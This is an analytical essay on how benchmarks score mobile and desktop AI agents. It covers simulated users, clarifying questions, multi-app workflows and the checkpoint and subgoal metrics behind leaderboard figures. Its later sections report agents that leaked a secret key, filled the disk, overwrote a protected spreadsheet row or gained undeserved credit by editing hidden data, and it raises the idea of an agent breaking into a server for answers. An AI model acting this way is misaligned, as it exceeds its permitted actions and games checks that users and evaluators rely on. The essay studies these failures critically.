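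When an instruction omits details that only the user knows, a benchmark needs a simulated user, a model that answers the agent's questions in place of a person. The simulated user gets the full request, and the agent gets a version with some details removed. Mobile-Bench-v2, an older phone benchmark, relied on scripted replies, which can't handle unexpected questions. OSWorld 2.0 also has a simulated user, for longer desktop work.

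### AmbiBench's list of requirements

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, begin with what the user wants and write the instruction afterwards. They divide each goal into atomic requirements, which are too small to divide further. In one example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal, a medium Coke Zero with it, and no ice in the drink. The instruction can take four forms:

- Detailed: all three requirements, plus the steps to carry out in the app.
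- Standard: all three requirements without the steps.
- Incomplete: the meal, but not the drink or the ice.
- Ambiguous: just "Order a hamburger meal."

The benchmark has 240 tasks in 25 apps, and 108 of them require the agent to ask the user a question. GPT-5 plays the user. It reveals hidden details only if the instruction is incomplete or ambiguous, and says it has no preference about anything else. If the instruction is complete, it tells the agent to decide for itself.

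After the run, a model judge marks each requirement 1 or 0. An agent that orders the right meal and drink but leaves the ice in gets the vector (1, 1, 0), so a developer can see which requirement it missed. Its requirement coverage is two thirds, but the task counts as a failure because success requires every mark to be 1.

Like AndroidWorld's half marks, coverage weights every part equally, so leaving the ice in lowers the score as much as ordering the wrong burger. An agent that buys the wrong meal also gets more credit than one that stops without buying anything, though the user may prefer the one that stopped. The judge marks a requirement as met if any step of the run shows evidence of it, so an agent that chose "no ice" and later undid the choice could still get the mark.

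Two further measures score the agent's questions. Information gain is the share of missing details that the agent obtained by asking. Dialogue compliance is the share of its questions that break none of four rules. A question breaks a rule if it asks for something the agent already knows, concerns something the agent should decide, asks for a choice without giving options, or asks permission for a trivial step.

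Suppose the agent receives the incomplete burger request. It asks whether the user wants Coke or Coke Zero, then asks whether to press the confirm button. It has obtained one of the two missing details, and one of its two questions was acceptable, so it scores 50% on both measures.

Sun and colleagues tested seven agents. The best, a version of the Fairy agent framework, completed 40.4% of all tasks. AutoGLM completed 35.4% overall, including 65.2% of the detailed tasks but none of the ambiguous ones. It had no way to ask for the missing details in this test, so its zero doesn't show whether it would have asked.

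Fairy completed 26.2% of the incomplete tasks. When the researchers reran the tasks it had completed without letting it ask questions, it completed none of them. They conclude that interaction is necessary, but the benchmark's design makes this result likely because the hidden values were chosen to differ from the app's defaults. For example, if the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. This stops agents from passing by accident, but in ordinary use the default is often what the person wants.

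The agents asked too few questions. Qwen3-VL-8B had 88.9% dialogue compliance but only 2.4% information gain, and even Fairy's information gain was only 17.7%. An agent can score high on compliance by asking very few questions, so compliance means little on its own.

### MobileWorld's missing email address

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves a necessary detail out of the instructions for 45 of its 201 tasks. One instruction is to email "Hello" to Kevin. The annotators removed his address from the instruction and made sure it wasn't on the phone either. GPT-4.1 plays the user and supplies the address if the agent asks. To score the task, a program then runs an ordinary state check on the phone or the app's database.

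The three strongest systems each paired a general model with a smaller one that located buttons. The system with GPT-5 completed 62.2% of the 45 tasks, compared with 37.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 24.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the three on tasks with complete instructions, at 55.6%. It asked an average of 0.36 questions per interaction task, while GPT-5 asked 1.11. In one failure that Kong and colleagues describe, an agent that had to find the driving distance from the user's hometown to Tianjin assumed that the hometown was Shanghai.

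MobileWorld also reports a measure called user interaction quality. A completed interaction task earns 1 divided by the number of questions asked, and any other result earns 0. The benchmark adds up these marks and divides by the number of interaction tasks plus the number of other tasks in which the agent asked something:

interaction quality = sum of marks / (interaction tasks + other tasks with a question)

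Needless questions therefore lower the score wherever they occur. An agent that guesses correctly instead of asking earns nothing on this score, although the task still counts towards its success rate. The formula also penalises sensible questions if they are asked separately. If a task leaves out both an address and a date, an agent that asks about them in two messages gets half the score of one that asks about both in a single message.

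### KnowU-Bench's habits and unprompted help

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a personal history by giving the agent a log of what the user has done. GPT-4o simulates the user and has a written profile that the agent can't see. The four invented users are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The benchmark runs on a live Android emulator with 23 apps and has 42 general tasks with complete instructions, 86 personalised tasks and 64 proactive ones.

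In one task, the researcher asks for a light lunch on a reasonable budget. His log includes an order for Kung Pao chicken without peanuts and several orders through an app called Tuantuan. The agent has to work out that he avoids peanuts and usually uses Tuantuan, or ask him.

A program checks fixed facts, such as whether an order exists, and a model judges how well the result fits the user's preferences. For many personalised tasks, the score combines the two:

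score = λ × program's score + (1 − λ) × judge's score

The weight λ is smaller when more of the task depends on preferences. A task counts as a success only if the score exceeds 0.99, so a small deduction by the judge is enough to fail it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall result of 11 models. It completed about 81% of the general tasks but 44.2% of the personalised ones, where its average score was 78.9%. Part of that gap comes from the strict threshold, but the failures were often serious. The researchers attribute two thirds of them to the agent not asking for information it needed, and only 4.2% to trouble with the screen.

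In the proactive tasks, the agent gets no instruction. It sees the time, the place, the screen and the log, and it can act, suggest something or do nothing. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, ordering coffee might suit one person and annoy another. Three rates describe the agent's behaviour:

- Act: how often it helps when help is appropriate.
- Silent: how often it does nothing when nothing is needed.
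- Stop: how often it gives up after the user declines.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest Act rate (70.8%), Qwen3.5-397B the highest Silent rate (73.7%), and Qwen3.5-122B the highest Stop rate (83.3%). Qwen3.5-397B's Act rate was only 31.8%. An agent that never did anything would have a perfect Silent rate, so a company that published only that rate could make a useless agent look safe.

### Was the question necessary?

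AmbiBench and MobileWorld give the agent no personal history, so they can't test whether it asks for something it should have inferred. *iPrefBench* (October 2026) tests this by labelling each missing detail as inferable from the history or known only to the user. It has 130 tasks in 26 simulated iPhone apps, and the agent normally receives the history as a log of 3,051 events.

One request is to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The log shows which restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Two measures score the questions:

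recall = user-only details obtained / all user-only details

precision = user-only details obtained / all details requested

If the agent asks which restaurant and what time, it obtains one of the two details that only the user knows and asks one unnecessary question, so its recall and precision are both 50%. Repeating a question lowers precision further.

*iPrefBench* reports results for seven models. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations but fully completed only 47.7% of the tasks, mostly because it made choices the user didn't want. It had the highest recall, at 44.2%, with 65.8% precision. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision, at 77.1%, but its recall was 23.9%.

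Some agents considered asking the user but guessed instead. Others never noticed there was a choice to make. One of these booked a flight on the dates the app had filled in. More history didn't help with this, and Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it received more of the log.

The researchers then told two models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. But its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of its requests were unnecessary. Whether the higher success rate is worth the extra questions depends on how much the user minds being asked. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask better questions, also finds that agents with similar asking rates can differ widely in how well they judge when a question is needed.

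### How penalties change the ranking

The four benchmarks treat the same behaviour differently, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | Correct guess without asking | Needless question | Acting without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiBench | Task passes, but no information gain | Lowers dialogue compliance | No separate score |
| MobileWorld | Task passes, but earns 0 for interaction quality | Lowers interaction quality | No separate score |
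| KnowU-Bench | Full credit | Lowers interaction efficiency after the first question | Silent and Stop rates |
| iPrefBench | Task can pass, but recall falls | Lowers precision | No separate score |

KnowU-Bench calculates interaction efficiency by dividing the task score by the number of questions the agent asks, counting zero questions as one. An agent that guesses correctly without asking therefore gets full marks, while MobileWorld's formula gives it zero.

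As in VenusBench-Mobile's conflict tasks, a success rate gives the same zero to an agent that emails the wrong Kevin and one that stops because it has no address. Phone benchmarks could separate these outcomes, as *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) does for agents that manage software systems. It records whether the agent acted on the wrong target or exceeded its task and, if it didn't act, whether it asked, refused or deferred.

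To see how much the penalties matter, suppose three agents each receive 100 requests:

| Agent | Requests fulfilled | Wrong guesses | Needless questions | Unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 78 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 80 | 5 | 60 | 0 |

By success rate alone, C is the best. But each agent can come first if the score subtracts penalties from the number of requests fulfilled:

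- If needless questions and unrequested actions cost 1 point each, and wrong guesses cost nothing extra, A leads with 65, followed by B with 58 and C with 20.
- If every fault costs half a point, B leads with 64, followed by A with 55 and C with 47.5.
- If a wrong guess costs 1 point, a needless question 0.1 and an unrequested action 3, C leads with 69, followed by A with 44.5 and B with 39.

No set of penalties is right for every task. Most people would rather get a drink with ice than answer three questions about it, but they would want the agent to ask before sending money to Kevin if they have two contacts with that name. A benchmark could set the penalties task by task, or publish the separate counts and let readers apply their own penalties.

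On MobileWorld's interaction tasks, Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS had a higher success rate than Gemini 3 Pro (32.4% against 24.4%) but lower interaction quality (0.13 against 0.19), and it asked more than three times as many questions. The difference in success may be smaller than reported, because 32.4% doesn't match a whole number of passes out of the 45 interaction tasks. The published totals fit 12 passes out of 37 tasks, which would be 26.7% of all 45 and one pass more than Gemini 3 Pro.

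### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The best evidence comes from customer-service agents, not phone agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, most of which made the tasks easier.

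Simulated customers were more polite than people and often volunteered all the relevant details at once. A real customer might say only that they need help with a return. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in their study, but it resembled them less overall.

The choice of simulated user also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. AmbiBench, MobileWorld, KnowU-Bench and iPrefBench each use a single model as the simulated user for their main results. In iPrefBench, Claude Sonnet 5 is the simulated user, the judge and one of the agents under test.

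These findings may not carry over fully to phones. iPrefBench tells its simulated user to answer only what the agent asks, which removes one of the main ways simulated customers were too helpful. People checked 89 of its answers and found 86 valid, meaning they matched the user's profile without adding or omitting anything. This shows that the simulated user follows its script, but not that a person would answer the same way. A real user might give a vague reply such as "the normal one", misread the question or be too busy to answer when it arrives.

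The phone benchmarks' other comparisons with people test the scoring. Three experts labelled 100 AmbiBench runs, and the judge's marks for requirements closely matched theirs (an overlap of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1). For KnowU-Bench, four experts rated 26 runs, and the combined score was closer to their ratings than the program's checks alone were. A study like Zhou and colleagues', in which people answer a phone agent's questions, would be much more informative about the simulated users.

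Even a realistic simulated user can only report the intent that the benchmark gives it. Some AmbiBench tasks involve choices that a person would make only after seeing the options, such as which nearby shop to visit, but AmbiBench fixes these choices in advance. It can also penalise an agent for asking about something outside its predefined list, even if a real user would have welcomed the question.

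One alternative is to collect intentions from users. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses phone logs from 90 people who wrote short statements of what they were trying to do as they switched between apps. The benchmark also includes many intentions written by models, and it tests whether agents can recognise and predict intentions, not whether they ask good questions. But collecting statements from users this way could supply the hidden intent for a benchmark that tests agents' questions.

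Preferences inferred from history can also be out of date. iPrefBench includes 10 tasks in which the user's habits have changed, for example from window seats to aisle seats, and another 11 in which the instruction contradicts the user's usual pattern. In both groups, agents made the right personal choices less often than in the benchmark as a whole.

When a user's habits have changed, the benchmark treats recent behaviour as showing what the user wants now. That is usually a sensible guess, but someone might have taken aisle seats for a few months because of a bad knee and now want the window again. An agent that asked about the seat would lose precision, because the benchmark treats the answer as something the agent should have inferred.

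## How is long work across several apps scored?

Besides asking the right question, an agent doing an hour-long job across several apps has to carry what it learns in one app into the next and notice when something changes along the way. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests this with 108 workflows. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per workflow, compared with about two minutes per task in the original OSWorld.

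The workflows use desktop programs and 31 websites that the benchmark hosts itself, including imitations of an email service, a bank and a team chat. The data has to agree across sites, so that an order confirmation in the user's email matches a charge in the bank account. In ten of the tasks, circumstances change while the agent is working, for example when a new email arrives.

### One expense claim

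In one task, the user wants to submit a reimbursement claim in an expense system called ExpenseFlow. The company's guideline is already open on the screen. As *OSWorld 2.0* describes the task, the agent has to:

1. read the guideline to find the right account codes and the documents to upload
2. find the receipts and e-tickets in the user's email, and the travel charges in the bank account
3. take the user's employee details from an earlier expense report, because the instruction doesn't give them
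4. revise the claim when a new email arrives
5. ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence
6. review the claim and submit it

Suppose a benchmark scored this with a chain of app-level checks: the agent opened the guideline, found a receipt, found a bank charge, filled in the form and submitted it. An agent could pass all five and still claim the wrong amount, because none of the checks compares the form with the bank charge. An agent would also pass if it filled in the form correctly but then ignored the new email, or if it attached a genuine receipt to the wrong expense. A check confined to one app can't detect these mistakes, because finding them requires comparing information across apps.

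Checks on the submitted claim would catch all three mistakes if whoever wrote the checks had worked out the correct values. But they wouldn't show whether the agent asked about the inconsistency or guessed correctly.

### Checkpoints on the final state

OSWorld 2.0 tests the final state of each task against an average of 27.25 checkpoints. A checkpoint is a single condition, such as the right account code on a claim. The order in which the agent meets them doesn't matter, so any route to the right result can earn full credit.

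Programs test most checkpoints. Models grade what a program can't easily test, such as whether an email suits its context. Their grades make up 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the score on any one task. Each model follows a yes-or-no checklist, and the developers accepted the instructions given to a model only if it consistently graded both correct end states and similar-looking wrong ones accurately.

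A share of 11.53% can have a larger effect on the number of finished tasks. If an agent meets 26 program-tested checkpoints and a model wrongly rejects the only remaining one, the task counts as unfinished. In the published runs, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the agents under test.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

The benchmark reports two scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints the agent met per task, with some checkpoints weighted more heavily than others. In the June results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both, with 20.6% binary completion and a 54.8% partial score.

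Binary completion falls quickly as the number of checkpoints grows. If an agent meets each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of meeting them all is:

0.95^27 ≈ 0.25

This agent would have a partial score of 95% but would finish only a quarter of its tasks.

Real errors cluster, as they did in the action-matching tests. If they were independent, an agent that met 54.8% of checkpoints would almost never finish anything, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 finished about a fifth of its tasks. The two published figures show how it did on the tasks it left unfinished. If *b* is binary completion and *m* is the average credit on unfinished tasks, then:

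partial score = b + m × (1 − b)

For Claude Opus 4.8, *m* is about 43%, so it typically earned a little under half of the credit on tasks it didn't finish.

Binary completion is the more useful score for someone who wants to hand over an expense claim without checking it. The accounts department may return a claim with 26 of 27 details right, and the user might have to check the entire claim to find the error. Binary completion is also the better basis for estimating cost. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it finished.

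The partial score is more useful when a person plans to finish the job and can easily see what is missing, as with a half-edited video. Developers can also use it to track progress, as with AndroidWorld's half marks. But it doesn't measure how much work remains, because one missing checkpoint might take a minute to fix while another might mean starting again.

Agents with similar average scores can also differ in how often they achieve nothing. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 49%, but GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%.

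Longer tasks lower binary completion further. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished a task that takes more than 163 minutes. The benchmark's developers see this as a limit on how long agents can keep track of a job. That is probably part of the reason, but if longer tasks have more checkpoints, completion would fall even for an agent that was equally reliable on each one. With 54 checkpoints instead of 27, the agent in the example above would finish 6% of its tasks.

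### Which number is in the headline?

Epoch AI charts agents on OSWorld 2.0 by binary completion, while Steel.dev, which tracks published results, ranks them by partial score. Reports that don't name the measure can therefore give very different impressions of the same agent.

On OSWorld 2.0, Simular's agent Sai had a partial score of 73.0% and a binary completion of 28.25%, so a person would have had to finish or correct nearly 72% of the tasks. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, August 2026) reported the partial score as a "success rate" and inferred that Sai could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help.

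In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.33% binary completion and a 77.67% partial score. Snorkel, a data company, helped develop the benchmark. The leaderboard did not include the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table combines some of the leaderboard's figures with companies' own results, as listed by Steel.dev.

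| System | Source of the figures | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | Leaderboard, first entry | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | Leaderboard, second entry | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Leaderboard | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaderboard | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
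| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks that run offline | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, on the offline subset, best of three runs | Not listed | 69.2% |

Agents can rank differently on partial score and binary completion. Sai's partial score is higher than either figure for Muse Spark 1.3, but its binary completion is lower than both. OpenAI compares partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show progress between the two models, but not how many more tasks a user could hand over.

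Even scores on the same measure may not be comparable. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same effort setting and tools, but the two binary scores differ by 13 points, possibly because the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading.

The number of tasks may also differ. A single run of 108 tasks can't produce a score of 44.33%, because 47 passes would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. The score does match 43 passes out of 97, which would mean 11 tasks weren't counted. If Claude Opus 5 had failed all 11, its binary completion would be 39.8%.

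### Auditing the checkpoints in both directions

The benchmark has more than 2,900 checkpoints, so some are likely to be wrong. Before release, a coding agent wrote tests of each task's scoring rules, two people did each task from start to finish, and several leading agents attempted it. The developers used the results to look for undeserved credit and undeserved failures.

An agent might earn undeserved credit by taking a shortcut, such as editing a project's hidden data without producing the result the user wanted, or because a checkpoint tests too little. In the walking-route example from the first section, a checker that tested only the waypoints would accept a driving route. A better checker would also test the mode of travel and, because the user asked for the shortest route, the distance.

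The developers also looked for good work that lost credit over harmless differences, such as formatting. If a task had a limited range of valid results, they loosened the check or used a model as the judge. Otherwise, they made the instruction more specific or removed the task.

A run can meet every checkpoint and still cause harm, because the benchmark reports side effects separately from completion and checks for them in only some tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a code repository to GitLab as requested, but included a file containing a secret access key. Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Neither run should pass a goal-level check as defined here.

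### How agents lose track

The agents in the June tests could usually click the right button or write the necessary code. Their failures on long tasks came more from dropping requirements in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule, and from overlooking messages that arrived while they were working.

In one task, the agent has to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet. While it is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to keep following the old rules. GPT-5.5 also edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Claude Opus 4.7 left the existing rows intact but missed an approval stored in another system.

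Agents also guessed or continued when they should have asked. In a visa-document task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

Finally, many agents treated submission as proof that the work was correct. On the expense claim, an agent could read the account rules, compare the bank charges and submit the form, yet leave fields wrong or documents missing. When the developers categorized the agents' activity, error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of it for every model.

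Some failures had a simpler cause, such as a pop-up that keeps moving around the screen on a hotel-booking site. A person closes it easily, but the agent works from a screenshot and clicks where the close button used to be. Partly because of problems like this, only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents.

### Scoring the steps along the way

A check of the final state can show that an agent's claim is wrong, but not where the agent went wrong. OSWorld-Pro, the September 2026 benchmark mentioned in the first section, is meant to show where. Its 305 tasks use an average of 3.45 apps each and have 2,814 subgoals in total. A language model proposed the subgoals and assigned each one to an app, and people corrected the list. The benchmark includes only tasks whose subgoals must be completed in order.

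GPT-5.6 Sol judges each run in full, which can include hundreds of screenshots. For every step, it decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Dong reports 94.1% agreement between the judge and people on whether a subgoal was completed, close to the 95.6% agreement between independent human reviewers.

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Despite the emphasis on subgoals, the 75.7% counts only tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. Across all tasks, it completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals.

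The benchmark scores only feasible subgoals. If a subgoal requires a menu option that doesn't exist, the agent can get full marks without completing it. This is fair to the agent, but the user may not have got what they asked for.

As with other judges that assess single criteria, this agreement doesn't show how often the verdict on a whole task is right. Tasks average 9.2 subgoals, so if errors were independent, a judge that is right on 94.1% of subgoals would make at least one mistake in about 43% of tasks. Its errors probably cluster, and not every error changes a task's result, so the effect on the score should be smaller.

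Dong also argues that the judge doesn't seem to favour itself, because it ranks four Claude models above GPT-5.6 Sol by finished tasks. By share of subgoals completed, however, the top three models are all from the GPT-5.6 family, with 92.8% to 93.2%. They may deserve those places, but the ranking by finished tasks doesn't rule out bias.

### Do subgoals reward progress or impose a route?

Scoring by subgoal does give credit for progress. Under an all-or-nothing score, an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both get zero. The step labels can also reveal different kinds of waste, which a final-state check would miss and a developer would fix in different ways. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task but spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. MiniMax M3 often missed what it was trying to click, and only 39.0% of its clicks made progress, compared with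 89.0% for Claude Opus 5.

But each subgoal belongs to a particular app and has a place in a sequence. Suppose a task is to extract some figures from an archive and chart them, and one subgoal is to open the archive in Archive Manager. An agent that extracts the file with a terminal command gets the same figures, but the judge could mark the subgoal as missed. The task would then count as unfinished even if the chart was correct. Subgoal scoring can therefore penalize a valid alternative method, as action matching does, although it checks larger steps.

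The results for two Claude models may reflect this. Claude Opus 5 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in binary completion on OSWorld 2.0, which accepts any route, but slightly behind on OSWorld-Pro (75.7% against 77.7%). Claude Opus 5 may more often take routes that the subgoals don't include, though the difference on OSWorld-Pro is only about six tasks and could be due to chance.

Dong argues for scoring the process because capable agents may reach the right result by unacceptable means, such as breaking into a server to find the answers. Checking subgoals would reveal this if the agent skipped some of them, but not if it completed every subgoal and also did something harmful, because the subgoals cover only what the agent should do.

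OSWorld-Pro also counts a subgoal as complete if the agent completed it at any step, even if the agent later undid it. An agent that entered the right amount on an expense claim and then overwrote it would still get credit for it. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on a personalised desktop, avoids this by telling its judge to fail any requirement that a later step undid.

Better wording would solve part of the problem, as with ProBench's cheapest-mouse example. "Have the figures from the archive available" can be done by any method, while "open the archive in Archive Manager" makes sense only if the user asked for that app.
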